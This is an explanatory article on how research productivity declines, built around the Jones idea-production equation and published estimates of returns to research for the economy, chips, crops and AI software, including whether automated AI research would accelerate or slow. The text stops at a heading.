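# How fast research productivity declines in software and AI development, and why the estimates disagree

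## The research equation and what its parameters mean

Research productivity is the growth rate of a technology divided by the research effort that goes into it. If a thousand engineers make a program 10% more efficient in one year, and a decade later it takes two thousand engineers to gain another 10%, research productivity has halved. Economists have found such declines in crop yields, medicine, computer chips and the US economy as a whole, and they usually say that ideas get harder to find.

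Forecasters care how steeply research productivity declines in software because AI systems already do part of the research that improves AI, and may later do all of it. If they do, whether progress speeds up or slows down in the forecasters' growth models depends on whether a single ratio is above or below 1. Published estimates of that ratio run from about 0.25 to above 3.

### From an accounting identity to the Jones equation

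Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from the identity that a technology's growth rate equals research productivity times the number of researchers. For the United States, they measure technology by total factor productivity, the part of economic output that measured labour and capital do not explain. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, American research effort rose 23-fold while research productivity fell by a factor of 41. Growth fell by less than half because the number of researchers kept rising.

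Measured research productivity depends on what counts as one idea. Bloom and colleagues define ideas as proportional improvements, so going from 100 to 110 counts as much as going from 1,000 to 1,100. A team that added the same absolute amount every year would therefore show falling research productivity. They concede that a more accurate title for their paper might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

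The identity describes the past without explaining why research productivity falls. Charles Jones, one of the paper's four authors, had proposed a rule for that in 1995, and economists and AI researchers have since carried it over from whole economies to single technologies. In the notation of Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of ways to estimate the rule, the Jones equation reads:

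(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) I^λ

The left side of the equation is the growth rate of *A*, the level of the technology. In work on software, *A* usually means software efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance, so halving the computation a program needs for the same job doubles *A*. According to Erdil and colleagues, the equation suits a measure of progress if exponentially growing research should eventually make that measure grow exponentially too. A score that rises by a few points a year doesn't meet this condition, so an analyst has to convert it first, for instance by working out how much extra computing power would have produced the same gain.

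*I* is research input per unit of time, such as the number of researchers, or research spending divided by wages. Researchers disagree about whether *I* should include computing power for experiments as a separate input. The constant θ accounts for the choice of units. Doubling θ makes progress twice as fast at any given *A* and *I*, but does not affect whether progress speeds up or slows down.

The exponent β measures how steeply research productivity falls as the technology improves. Take λ = 1 for the moment. Research productivity is then θ A^(−β), and every doubling of *A* divides it by 2^β. At β = 0 nothing is lost. At β = 0.5 each doubling costs about 29% of research productivity, at β = 1 it costs half, and at β = 3 only an eighth remains. A negative β would mean that ideas get easier to find. (Jones himself writes φ = 1 − β, and AI papers vary in their notation too.)

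The exponent λ determines how much progress speeds up when more people work at once. Doubling the research input multiplies the rate of progress by 2^λ, so the rate doubles at λ = 1 but rises by only 41% at λ = 0.5. Economists call the shortfall "stepping on toes," and it arises because researchers working in parallel chase the same ideas or wait for one another's results.

If λ is below 1, research productivity, θ A^(−β) I^(λ−1), falls both as the technology advances and as the field gets more crowded. For example, if λ were 0.5 for the American economy, the 23-fold rise in effort would by itself have cut research productivity by a factor of about 4.8 (the square root of 23). Ideas getting harder to find would account for the remaining factor of roughly 8.5 in the 41-fold decline. The same data therefore imply a smaller β if one assumes a lower λ.

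Older growth theory, such as Paul Romer's 1990 model, set β = 0 and λ = 1. With these values, a fixed number of researchers sustains exponential growth forever, and a subsidy that permanently enlarges the research workforce permanently raises the growth rate. When β is above zero, growth under a fixed workforce slows over time. At β = 1, for example, *A* rises by the same amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage of its current level.

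### The returns to research effort

Most of the debate about AI concerns the ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β, which goes by the name "returns to research effort". Its meaning comes out of the solution to the equation. Moving all the terms in *A* to one side and integrating from time t₁ to time t₂ gives

A(t₂)^β − A(t₁)^β = βθ ∫ I^λ dt

With λ = 1, the integral on the right is cumulative research input, the total researcher-years spent between the two dates. Once *A* has grown far beyond its starting level, the starting term hardly matters, and *A* is proportional to cumulative input raised to the power 1/β. Each doubling of cumulative input then doubles *A* 1/β times, which is *r* times. With λ below 1, each doubling of cumulative input still doubles *A* roughly *r* times, provided research input grows exponentially.

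Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, describe the returns to research by how much software efficiency rises when the research input doubles. If efficiency doubles, the returns are 1, and if it quadruples, they are 2. The input has to be cumulative, because doubling a company's staff would not immediately double the efficiency of its software.

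A second route to *r* needs much less information. Take logarithms of the Jones equation and differentiate with respect to time. Writing g_A for the growth rate of the technology and g_I for the growth rate of research input, the result is

d(log g_A)/dt = λ g_I − β g_A

Balanced growth is the state in which input and output both grow at constant exponential rates. There g_A does not change, the left side is zero, and λ g_I = β g_A. Rearranged:

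r = λ/β = g_A / g_I

If a field's research workforce grows by 10% a year and its technology improves by 5% a year, *r* is 0.5. Dividing the technology's growth rate by the workforce's is called the growth-ratio method, though some papers call it the naive method. It needs only two numbers, which is why it is popular in fields with poor records.

It is exact only in balanced growth. By the second-to-last equation, growth slows when the technology grows faster than *r* times the growth of input, and speeds up when the technology grows more slowly than that. This adjustment can take a long time. Near balance, the gap between the two rates closes at a rate of about λ g_I per year, so with λ = 0.5 and research input growing at 20% a year, half the gap remains after seven years. Many software records cover little more than a decade, so a growth ratio taken from one of them may reflect the field's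 starting point as much as its true *r*.

When *A* and *I* both grow at steady exponential rates, any pair of β and λ with the right ratio fits the data equally well. As Erdil and colleagues point out, a regression on such data can recover *r* but not β or λ separately. This is a problem because forecasters need more than *r*.

### When AI does the research

So far *I* has come from outside the equation, as companies and governments hired more people. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the survey by Erdil and colleagues from the research group where they wrote it, works through the case in which AI systems do all the research themselves. Let *A* be the amount of research work, in human-equivalent hours, that AI delivers for a given amount of computation. If the stock of computing power *c* is fixed, research input is simply I = cA: software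 that is twice as efficient amounts to twice as many researchers. Putting this into the Jones equation gives

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ c^λ A^(λ−β)

The sign of the exponent λ − β determines whether the growth rate rises or falls as the technology improves. If λ is larger than β, which is the same as *r* above 1, the growth rate rises because each gain supplies more additional research than the next gain requires. If *r* is below 1, the growth rate falls. If *r* is exactly 1, the growth rate is constant and growth stays exponential. Epoch AI calls the rising case "foom" and the falling case "fizzle", nicknames it borrows from the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra.

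Progress can accelerate while research productivity falls, and it does so for any β between zero and λ. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find therefore does not show that progress from self-improving AI must slow down, though readers often take it that way.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate this with a toy model in which AI researchers write papers. One AI system writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two systems. If ideas get harder to find and the next doubling takes three papers, the two systems finish them in a month and a half. If the requirement keeps rising by half each time, every doubling takes 75% as long as the one before, and the doubling times add up to only eight months. If the requirement instead triples each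 time, from two papers to six to 18, the doublings take two months, three months and four and a half months, so progress slows. When the requirement exactly doubles each time, every doubling takes two months, and progress neither speeds up nor slows down.

In the Jones equation with λ = 1, the requirement that rises by half corresponds to a β of about 0.58 and an *r* of 1.7. The requirement that triples corresponds to a β of about 1.58 and an *r* of 0.63.

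With a constant human workforce, the growth rate can rise over time only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that measured values of β don't meet this condition in either traditional industries or software. If better AI leads to more research, β only has to be below λ, which can be true even when β is well above zero.

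The threshold of 1 depends on the assumption that research input rises in proportion to *A*, which can be questioned on several grounds. Epoch AI considers a fixed stock of computing power a conservative assumption, since in practice companies would keep buying chips. But it also warns that AI research requires experiments as well as thought. If the experiments that matter keep needing as much computation as before, however good the software gets, the simple model overstates the case for acceleration. *A* can also refer to different kinds of efficiency. The number of AI researchers multiplies when a finished model takes less computation to run, but several of the available estimates measure reductions in the computation needed for training.

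Cunningham and colleagues replace the proportional link with two responses, that of AI capabilities to more efficient algorithms and that of research effort to those capabilities. In their model, progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of these two responses and the returns to research exceeds 1. The simple threshold is the special case in which the two responses multiply to exactly 1. Their rough calculation of September 2026 found the feedback loop still too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself, though apparently getting stronger.

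### How long each doubling takes

The equation with AI researchers also gives the pace. Since the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), it is 2^(λ−β) times as high after *A* has doubled, and every stage of the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the matching stage of the last one. The multiplier on successive doubling times is therefore

2^(β−λ)

and it stays the same for as long as β and λ do. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a slightly more general version, 2^(β−λα), where α is the weight of thinking work relative to computing power for experiments; α = 1 gives the formula above.

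Eth and Davidson give an example with λ = 1 and a first doubling of one month. At *r* = 0.7, β is about 1.43 and the multiplier 1.35, so each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. The second takes 41 days, and the next three take 55, 74 and 100. Although progress slows, the five doublings produce a 32-fold improvement in about ten months. They think this may be similar to the yearly gain of recent frontier AI from better software, better chips and higher spending combined.

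At *r* = 3, β is one third, the multiplier is 0.63, and each doubling takes about 37% less time than the last. The first doubling takes a month and the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, so the same 32-fold improvement takes about 74 days. Infinitely many doublings would take only 2.7 months in total, at which point the bare equation puts *A* at infinity. No real technology gets there, so Davidson and Houlden let *r* shrink with every doubling until it reaches zero at an assumed ceiling on software efficiency. A measured *r* above 1 is therefore evidence about how an acceleration would begin, but little evidence about how far it would go.

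Whether doublings get longer or shorter depends only on *r*, but the size of the change also depends on λ. Substituting β = λ/r shows this, since the multiplier becomes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)). Erdil and colleagues' best fit for the chess program Stockfish has β = 0.476 and λ = 0.392, so *r* is about 0.82. If a technology with those exponents did its own research, each doubling would take about 6% longer than the last. With the same *r* but λ = 1, which many calculations assume for simplicity, each would take about 16% longer. If the first doubling took one month, a thousandfold improvement (ten doublings) would take 21 months with λ = 1 instead of 13.

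A low λ weakens acceleration in the same way. Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions are an *r* of 1.2 and a value of 0.3 for λα, which replaces λ in their version of the formula. Each doubling is then only about 3% shorter than the one before. At that rate, it would take twenty doublings, a millionfold improvement, for the pace of progress to double, and in their model *r* would be falling the whole time. So even with *r* above 1, acceleration could go unnoticed for some time. And because balanced-growth data reveal *r* but not λ, even a perfect growth-ratio estimate would not determine how fast progress accelerates.

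### The spread of published values

The table applies the formula to some published values of *r*. The row for the US economy is a thought experiment, since total factor productivity does not do research, but it illustrates how much the choice of *r* matters. The last two columns show how each doubling compares with the one before.

| Field and source | *r* | If λ = 1 | If λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
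| US economy, Erdil and colleagues | 0.25 | 8 times as long | 2.8 times as long |
| Chess engine, Erdil and colleagues | 0.82 | 16% longer | 8% longer |
| AI algorithms, rough value in Cunningham and colleagues | 1 | unchanged | unchanged |
| AI software after full automation, median in Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6% shorter |
| Computer vision, Erdil and colleagues | 1.44 | 19% shorter | 10% shorter |
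| Solvers for logical formulas, Erdil and colleagues | 3.54 | 39% shorter | 22% shorter |

If λ = 1 and the first doubling takes one month, the second would take eight months with the value at the top of the table and about 18 days with the value at the bottom.

Some of this spread is unsurprising, since research across an economy and research on a logic solver need not get harder at the same rate. The disagreement among estimates for AI software alone is harder to explain. Eth and Davidson's best guess from past data is about 1 to 4, which they cut to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for a fixed stock of computing power. Davidson and Houlden start from the same estimate for computer vision and put *r* anywhere from 0.4 to 3.6. Ho and Whitfill blame flawed data and flawed models for the lack of agreement. Nearly all of these figures come from the same short equation, so the differences must come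 from what each analyst counts as *A* and *I*, how they fit the exponents, and how they adjust the result afterwards.

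## Why the same parameter is reported with different signs

Charles Jones puts the yearly change in the technology on the left of his equation, where the version above has the growth rate:

dA/dt = θ A^φ I^λ

Dividing both sides by *A* turns the left side into the growth rate and lowers the exponent of *A* on the right from φ to φ − 1. In the earlier version that exponent is −β, so φ = 1 − β. An economist who reports φ = −2 and an AI researcher who reports β = 3 have therefore made the same estimate.

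β describes percentage gains and φ describes absolute ones. Suppose a fixed team raises a program's efficiency from 100 to 110 in a year, a gain of 10%. By the time efficiency has reached 400, the same team gains 20 points a year (5%) if φ = 0.5, but only 5 points a year (1.25%) if φ = −0.5. Research productivity has fallen either way.

Economists call a positive φ "standing on shoulders", because past discoveries help later researchers, and a negative φ "fishing out", because the easiest discoveries have already been made. When φ is between 0 and 1, past discoveries help, but too little to keep a fixed team's percentage growth from falling. The growth rate holds steady at φ = 1, and ideas get easier to find only when φ is above 1, so a positive sign alone doesn't show that they are getting easier to find.

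Cunningham and colleagues mostly avoid φ and β and instead use an elasticity, the percentage by which dA/dt rises when *A* rises by 1%. If the exponents are constant, this elasticity equals φ. They say it is "well below 1" in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, which means that β is well above zero.

The table converts four published values. Erdil and colleagues report the US figure of 3.1 from Bloom and colleagues, who compared the fall in research productivity with the rise in total factor productivity and assumed λ = 1. The Stockfish figure is Erdil and colleagues' own fit to the chess engine's development records. The 0.25 follows from Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions. The remaining value comes from *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation affects the economy. The last two columns show what happens when *A* doubles and research input stays the same.

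| Field and source | As published | β | Jones's φ | Growth rate | Absolute gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, Bloom and colleagues | β = 3.1 | 3.1 | −2.1 | falls 88% | falls 77% |
| Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues | β = 0.476 | 0.476 | 0.52 | falls 28% | rises 44% |
| AI software, *GATE* | φ_S = 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.68 | falls 20% | rises 60% |
| AI software, Davidson and Houlden | β = 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | falls 16% | rises 68% |

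The growth rate falls in every row. φ is negative only for the US economy, where even the absolute gains shrink.

### The GATE model's φ

In *GATE*, the equation for software reads

(1/S)(dS/dt) = θ_S S^(−φ_S) I^(λ_S)

where *S* is software efficiency and *I* is yearly spending on software research. The growth rate is on the left and the exponent has a minus sign, so φ_S is a β. Epoch AI's description fits this reading, since it associates a positive φ_S with fishing out and gives the returns to research as λ_S/φ_S. In Jones's terms the same software, with φ = 0.68, is a case of standing on shoulders. (The letter β does appear in *GATE*, but there it stands for the rate at which consumers discount the future.)

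In Jones's notation, the returns to research are r = λ/(1 − φ). φ_S corresponds to 1 − φ, so with λ = 0.4, a φ_S of 0.32 gives an *r* of 1.25. A reader who mistook 0.32 for Jones's φ would calculate 0.4/0.68, or 0.59, and conclude that self-improving software slows down, even though the *r* assumed in the model is above 1.

The text also gives two values of λ, 0.4 for research labour and 0.14 for research spending. The first is Erdil and colleagues' estimate for Stockfish, rounded. Epoch AI treats it as the value for human labour, although Erdil and colleagues measured input as the number of tests that Stockfish's testing platform completed each day. In *GATE*, however, *I* is money, and Epoch AI assumes that research labour responds to spending with an elasticity of about 0.35, so doubling the budget increases labour by only about 27%. Multiplying 0.4 by 0.35 gives 0.14. Doubling research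 labour would therefore speed up progress by 32%, compared with 10% for doubling the research budget.

Epoch AI calculated the 0.32 by dividing 0.4 by 1.25, which it took as a typical *r* from the software estimates of Erdil and colleagues. It did not fit the 0.32 to data. Dividing the model's default exponents, 0.14 by 0.32, therefore gives the return to research spending, 0.44, and not the return to research labour, which is still 1.25.

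A misprint in *GATE* adds to the confusion. Its list of software parameters gives λ_S a default of 0.0625 and a range of 0.14 to 1, so the default is outside the range. The 0.0625 and 0.14 were evidently swapped, since the list of hardware parameters has a default of 0.14 and a range starting at 0.0625, and Epoch AI's calculation of θ_S uses 0.14.

### Changing the unit of technology

The values of β and *r* depend on how *A* is measured, but not on the notation. For example, an astronomer can record progress in telescopes by the diameter of the largest mirror or by its area. Area is proportional to the square of diameter, so for the same telescopes its percentage growth rate is about twice as high.

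In general, suppose one analyst measures a technology as *A* and another as B = A^k, with *k* above zero. The growth rate of *B* is *k* times the growth rate of *A*. Putting A = B^(1/k) into the Jones equation gives

(1/B)(dB/dt) = kθ B^(−β/k) I^λ

The second analyst therefore finds β/k where the first found β. Both find the same λ, so the first calculates returns to research of *r* and the second calculates k × *r*.

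Dividing β by k = 4 changes the US economy's β from 3.1 to 0.775 and its φ from −2.1 to about +0.22. The data and every forecast stay the same, but the positive φ now indicates standing on shoulders instead of fishing out. The choice of unit can change whether φ is above or below zero, but not whether it is above or below 1, because φ = 1 − β and dividing β by a positive number cannot change its sign.

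Counting ideas as proportional improvements, as Bloom and colleagues do, doesn't settle which unit to use. If *A* grows exponentially, so does A^4.

Economists can measure technology as total factor productivity, which multiplies the combined contribution of capital and labour, or as a factor that multiplies labour alone, as in a growth model that Bloom and colleagues set out. If capital earns a third of national income, the labour-only measure equals total factor productivity raised to the power 1.5. Using the labour-only measure would reduce β from 3.1 to about 2.1 and raise *r* from 0.32 to 0.48.

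Under the fourfold rescaling, *r* rises from 0.32 to 1.29, but the threshold for accelerating progress also rises, from 1 to 4. An *r* above 1 therefore no longer means that progress would accelerate if the technology did its own research. The threshold of 1 assumes that doubling *A* doubles research input, whereas doubling *B* raises *A*, and with it research input, by only a factor of 2^(1/4), or about 19%. Comparing *r* with 1 makes sense only if *A* is measured in units where doubling the technology doubles research input.

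Davidson and Houlden therefore count software as having doubled when the same computing power can run twice as many copies of an AI system, or when the system has improved in some other way that speeds up AI progress equally. Their starting estimate of *r*, 1.4, comes from computer vision and is based on training efficiency instead. They estimate that one doubling of training efficiency is worth about two doublings in the number of copies (k = 2 in the notation above), so they raise *r* to 2.8.

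Unlike the fourfold rescaling of the US figure, which was pure algebra, this step relies on an empirical estimate of how many extra copies a better-trained system is worth, and that estimate could be wrong. If it were one doubling instead of two, *r* would stay at 1.4.

### Scores have to be converted first

Some measures of progress cannot serve as *A*, even when raised to a power. One example is the Elo rating of chess players and engines. Only the difference between two ratings predicts how the two will score against each other, and the zero point is arbitrary. An engine that goes from 3,000 to 3,050 gains 1.7%, but if the rating body added 1,000 points to everyone's rating, the same improvement would be a gain of 1.25%. The Jones equation describes percentage growth, so it has no definite meaning for such a scale.

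Using the raw rating anyway distorts the result. Suppose a fixed team adds 50 Elo points every year. Taken at face value, a constant absolute gain means φ = 0 and β = 1, so ideas appear to get harder to find quite fast. Erdil and colleagues instead convert a rating gap ΔE into a gain in efficiency:

efficiency factor = exp(ΔE / 142.987)

The constant comes from the Stockfish project's data on how much an engine's rating improves when it runs faster, and it implies that doubling the speed adds about 99 points. A gain of 50 points a year is therefore equivalent to a 42% annual gain in efficiency. A fixed team is producing steady exponential growth, so β is 0 and ideas are not getting harder to find.

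Erdil and colleagues' condition is that exponentially growing research should eventually produce exponential growth in measured output. Here the exponential of the rating meets that condition, but the raw rating doesn't. In other fields, they note, the right measure may be the recorded number itself or its logarithm. Taking the exponential doesn't work for a percentage score on a benchmark, because the score can't exceed 100, so an analyst needs to convert it to an equivalent amount of computing power.

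Even with the right kind of conversion, the estimate depends on the constant, because changing it has the same effect as changing *k*. If a doubling of speed were worth 70 Elo points instead of 99, every past improvement in Stockfish would count as a larger gain in efficiency. Stockfish's β would fall from 0.476 to about 0.34, and its *r* would rise from 0.82 to about 1.17. An error of this size in the constant would be enough to put the estimate of *r* on the wrong side of 1.

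Cunningham and colleagues face the same problem with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI benchmarks into one score. They define capabilities as the exponential of the index, so a 1% increase in training computation raises capabilities by about 6.5%. They assume more efficient algorithms have the same effect. They acknowledge that the 6.5 depends on the definition. If they had used the exponential of half the index, the figure would have been 3.25.

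Their test for acceleration gives the same result after the change. It multiplies this number by the response of research effort to capabilities, which would have doubled, so the product is the same under either definition. An analyst who can measure both responses doesn't need to find the one correct unit for capabilities, but has to state the unit when reporting only one of them.

### Comparing two papers

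Four checks remove most of the apparent disagreement between two published exponents.

1. Find the exponent in the equation itself, whatever letter the authors use. If the left side is the growth rate and the exponent has a minus sign, it is β. If the left side is dA/dt, the exponent is φ, which some authors write out as 1 − β.
2. Find out what a doubling of *A* means in each paper. If the second paper's measure is the first paper's raised to the power *k*, divide the first paper's β by *k* and multiply its *r* by *k* before comparing. To convert the second paper's figures instead, multiply β by *k* and divide *r* by *k*.
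3. Check what *I* counts. Changing the input, for example from researchers to dollars, changes λ and *r* but leaves β alone.
4. Find out whether the authors estimated λ or assumed it. If they assumed it, compare *r* before comparing β. The *r* of 0.245 that Erdil and colleagues fitted to the US data comes with a λ of 1.33 and a β of 5.42. With the same *r* and λ set to 1, β would be about 4.1.

Dividing the printed λ by the printed β gives 0.44 for *GATE* (0.14/0.32) and 2.4 for the model of Davidson and Houlden (0.6/0.25), so *GATE* looks far more pessimistic. Both denominators are β, so the first check changes nothing, but the units differ. If a doubling of software efficiency in *GATE* is also worth two doublings in the number of copies, its β of 0.32 becomes 0.16.

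The inputs differ too. *GATE* measures inputs in money, and its λ for labour is 0.4. Davidson and Houlden's λ is 0.6 when thinking work and computing power for experiments grow together, and they halve it to 0.3 when computing power is held fixed. Neither λ is a direct estimate for AI research, so *r* is the number to compare. It is 2.5 for *GATE* and 1.2 for Davidson and Houlden, which reverses the order. The remaining difference is one of judgement, because Davidson and Houlden's figure was 2.8 after the change of unit, and they reached 1.2 through further adjustments that Epoch AI did not make.

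## Estimates for the whole economy and for other technologies

Forecasters often compare their estimates of *r* for software with two older ones, about 0.3 for the US economy and about 5 for computer chips. Both come from Bloom and colleagues, who applied one method to the economy, several technologies and more than a thousand firms. The comparison is only useful if one knows why the same method gives such different results.

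### Research measured by what the money could hire

Bloom and colleagues use spending to calculate what they call the effective number of researchers. For the whole economy, they take the national accounts' figure for investment in "intellectual property products", which is mostly research and development but also includes spending on making software, books, music and films. They divide it by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. The result is the number of graduates the money could have hired.

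They divide research spending by wages instead of consumer prices because wages rise with technology. Suppose a fixed team produces steady growth. Its salaries go up as the economy grows, so its budget rises faster than inflation, and growth per dollar falls even though each researcher achieves as much as before. Dividing by wages corrects for this. It also partly adjusts for talent, since a field that hires less able people as it expands will pay them less.

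They set λ to 1 partly because they adjust for talent. They also expect researchers to duplicate less of each other's work when a field grows gradually than when it doubles within a year, and they note that economists have not agreed on a value for λ. A lower λ would shrink the decline in research productivity but not reverse it. Their conclusion would hold even if the growth of research effort were halved, which they consider extreme.

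With λ = 1, β is the yearly percentage fall in research productivity divided by the yearly growth of the technology. For the US economy, the 2017 working paper estimates that research productivity fell by 5.3% a year while total factor productivity grew by about 1.5%, and gives β as 3.4. The version published in 2020 lowered this to 3.1, which makes *r* about 0.32. Fernald and Jones (2014), in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, had used the growth-ratio method, dividing productivity growth of 1.61% a year by research growth of 4.2% to get 0.38. Their method assumes steady growth, but growth slowed over the period that Bloom and colleagues studied, which adds to the measured fall in research productivity. The later refit by Erdil and colleagues gives a lower value than both, about 0.25.

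### Chips, crops and medicine

The table gives the working paper's main results. Some crops have two figures because Bloom and colleagues calculated their research input in two ways. The last column is 1/β because λ is 1 throughout.

| Output | Period | Research productivity, change per year | β | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US total factor productivity | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 | 0.29 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
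| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −9.9% or −6.2% | 7.2 or 4.5 | 0.14 or 0.22 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | −7.3% or −4.4% | 6.3 or 3.8 | 0.16 or 0.26 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −6.1% or −3.3% | 6.8 or 3.7 | 0.15 or 0.27 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −3.4% or +1.3% | 2.5 or −0.9 | 0.4 or undefined |
| Sales of listed firms | three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 | 0.91 |

In the row for chips, β is far smaller than for the economy as a whole, even though research productivity fell faster. Each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip reduced research productivity by only about 13%, compared with about 90% for a doubling of the economy's total factor productivity. But the number of transistors grew by 35% a year, doubling every two years as Moore's law describes, so chips went through many more doublings. Bloom and colleagues think demand for better chips grew so fast that it was worth paying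 for ever more researchers despite the falling returns.

Tom Davidson estimates that *r* is about 7 for computing hardware over the long run and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, though he considers these values somewhat high. One reason they may be too high is that advances in other fields, such as materials science, improve chips but don't appear in the semiconductor industry's research budget. Bloom and colleagues note that such spillovers raise measured research productivity. If the spillovers grew over time, β would look smaller, and *r* larger, than they are for the industry's own research.

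*Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find* (Alston and Pardey, 2022) uses detailed evidence from American agriculture to reject the conclusion drawn from the crop results, but accepts that research effort has risen considerably relative to productivity growth. An essay published by the OECD cites broader measures of agricultural technology that also show progress slowing, and reports that a changing climate or more pests can't easily explain the slowdown.

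Medicine has no β to compare with software's, because Bloom and colleagues measure progress against cancer and heart disease in years of life saved, which is an absolute gain, while β describes percentage growth. They measure research effort by counting either publications or clinical trials. For cancer as a whole, research productivity fell by 0.6% a year when they counted publications and by 5.7% when they counted trials. In some areas of cancer research, productivity rose until the mid-1980s before it fell. Ideas can therefore get easier to find for a time in a young field, and an estimate from that period would be a poor guide to later decades.

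### What changes when patents count as ideas

Many economists estimate the same equation with patents. They treat new patents as the flow of ideas and past patents as the existing stock, and ask how the flow depends on the stock and on the number of researchers. Their results are much more favourable to future research. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, base their growth calculations on a survey of earlier estimates, from which they take an elasticity of 1/2 for the stock of ideas and 2/5 for research labour. In the notation used here, φ is 0.5, β is 0.5, λ is 0.4 and *r* is 0.8. (They write θ for φ and use β for the exponent on research equipment.)

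Two meta-analyses show the same pattern. According to Erdil and colleagues, Neves and Sequeira found in 2018 that returns to a larger stock of ideas diminish only weakly, and in 2020 that returns to doing more research at once diminish fairly strongly. These findings imply a low β and a low λ. Their effects on *r* partly cancel, so this literature is less optimistic about research returns than its φ suggests.

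Its φ nevertheless has the opposite sign from the −2.1 that Bloom and colleagues' β of 3.1 implies. Some of the conflict is a matter of definition. *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, reports that between 1968 and 2019 American patent applications grew by 3.2% a year, patents in force by 2.4%, and the effective number of researchers by about 2.5%. Applications per researcher therefore rose by 0.7% a year. But dividing applications by the patents already in force gives a percentage growth rate, and that rate per researcher fell by 1.6% a year. With λ = 1, the rise corresponds to a φ of about 0.3 and the fall to a β of about 0.7, which are the same estimate.

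The rest of the conflict is real, because the absolute number of new ideas per researcher rises when ideas are counted by patents, but even the absolute gain in total factor productivity per researcher falls. The choice of years doesn't explain this, since research productivity measured by total factor productivity fell eightfold between the 1960s and the 2000s alone. Either new ideas contributed less and less to the economy, or at least one of the two is a poor measure of new ideas.

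Both measures have known faults. Erdil and colleagues warn that changes in patent law can alter the number of patents without any change in research. Growiec and colleagues acknowledge that firms have become more willing to patent, which may have lowered the average quality of patents. Total factor productivity can change without new ideas when sales shift between more and less productive firms. According to a study that Growiec and colleagues cite, such shifts accounted for about half of American productivity growth from 1997 to 2015. If so, ideas contributed less than the raw figure, and correcting for this would push *r* below 0.32.

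Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, studied the steps from research to patents and from patents to growth separately, to find out where the link between research and growth weakened. They matched patents to nearly all American firms from 1977 onwards. Patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose over the period, as did citations and "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. When a firm raised its research spending by 1%, its patents rose by 0.26% at the start of the period and by 0.48% in the 2010s. Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link did not weaken. The growth that firms had in common, regardless of their patents, declined.

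This is good evidence against a collapse in the usefulness of patents, but it doesn't show that β is zero or negative, since patents per research dollar can rise at any φ above zero. The result also depends on the choice of firms, because patents per research dollar fell in a sample of only listed companies. Fort and colleagues also caution that unpatented ideas may be both more important for growth and harder to find.

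### Disputes over ideas and researchers

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues argue in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that the whole result depends on an arbitrary definition of an idea. Bloom and colleagues assume that one idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage, and find that research productivity fell 18-fold. If one idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, research productivity would have risen about 64,000-fold, because chips gained transistors over a million times as fast in 2014 as in 1971.

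This objection matters less to a forecaster than it appears to. The number of transistors also grew about a millionfold in that time. Over that improvement, an 18-fold fall in research productivity under one definition gives a β of 0.21, and a 64,000-fold rise under the other gives a φ of 0.79. The two results agree exactly, because β equals 1 − φ. The objection does apply to the paper's title, and to comparisons of medicine, where an idea adds years of life, with crops, where it raises yields by a percentage.

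Guzey and colleagues also attack the research series for chips, and show in four steps how the 18-fold rise in effort could disappear:

1. Counting only the share of each company's research that concerns semiconductors reduces the rise to eightfold, as Bloom and colleagues themselves report.
2. If half of the remaining work went to other products, such as sensors and solar cells, the rise is fourfold.
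3. If the most gifted engineers left for software, and the average researcher now has a quarter as many ideas, effective research did not rise at all.
4. If companies also became half as efficient as they aged, effective research fell by half.

Only the first step uses data about the companies' research. Guzey and colleagues present the other steps as a hypothetical exercise and say that constant research requirements would be implausible. Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by wages, which already captures part of the third step insofar as companies pay less able researchers less.

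The choice of research series does affect *r* for chips, by a factor of about four, but all the values are well above 1. In Bloom and colleagues' industry-wide variants, the rise in research effort ranges from eightfold, which gives an *r* of about 7.3, to 26-fold, which gives about 4.6. Guzey and colleagues' second step would raise *r* to about 11. The largest rises in effort, about 350-fold, come from counting only Intel, with or without its rival AMD, and give an *r* of about 2.6. But Intel grew from almost nothing and accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. Most of the plausible corrections raise *r*.

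Their objection to total factor productivity is harder to answer. In the United States, this measure fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose 38-fold and crop yields rose by 16%. In Italy, it was lower in 2019 than in 1970. The Jones equation doesn't allow a technology to get worse while people are doing research on it, so the measure must include much besides technology. Averaging over eight decades reduces the effect of recessions, but not the effect of lasting changes in how well an economy uses existing knowledge.

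### Equipment, firms and markets

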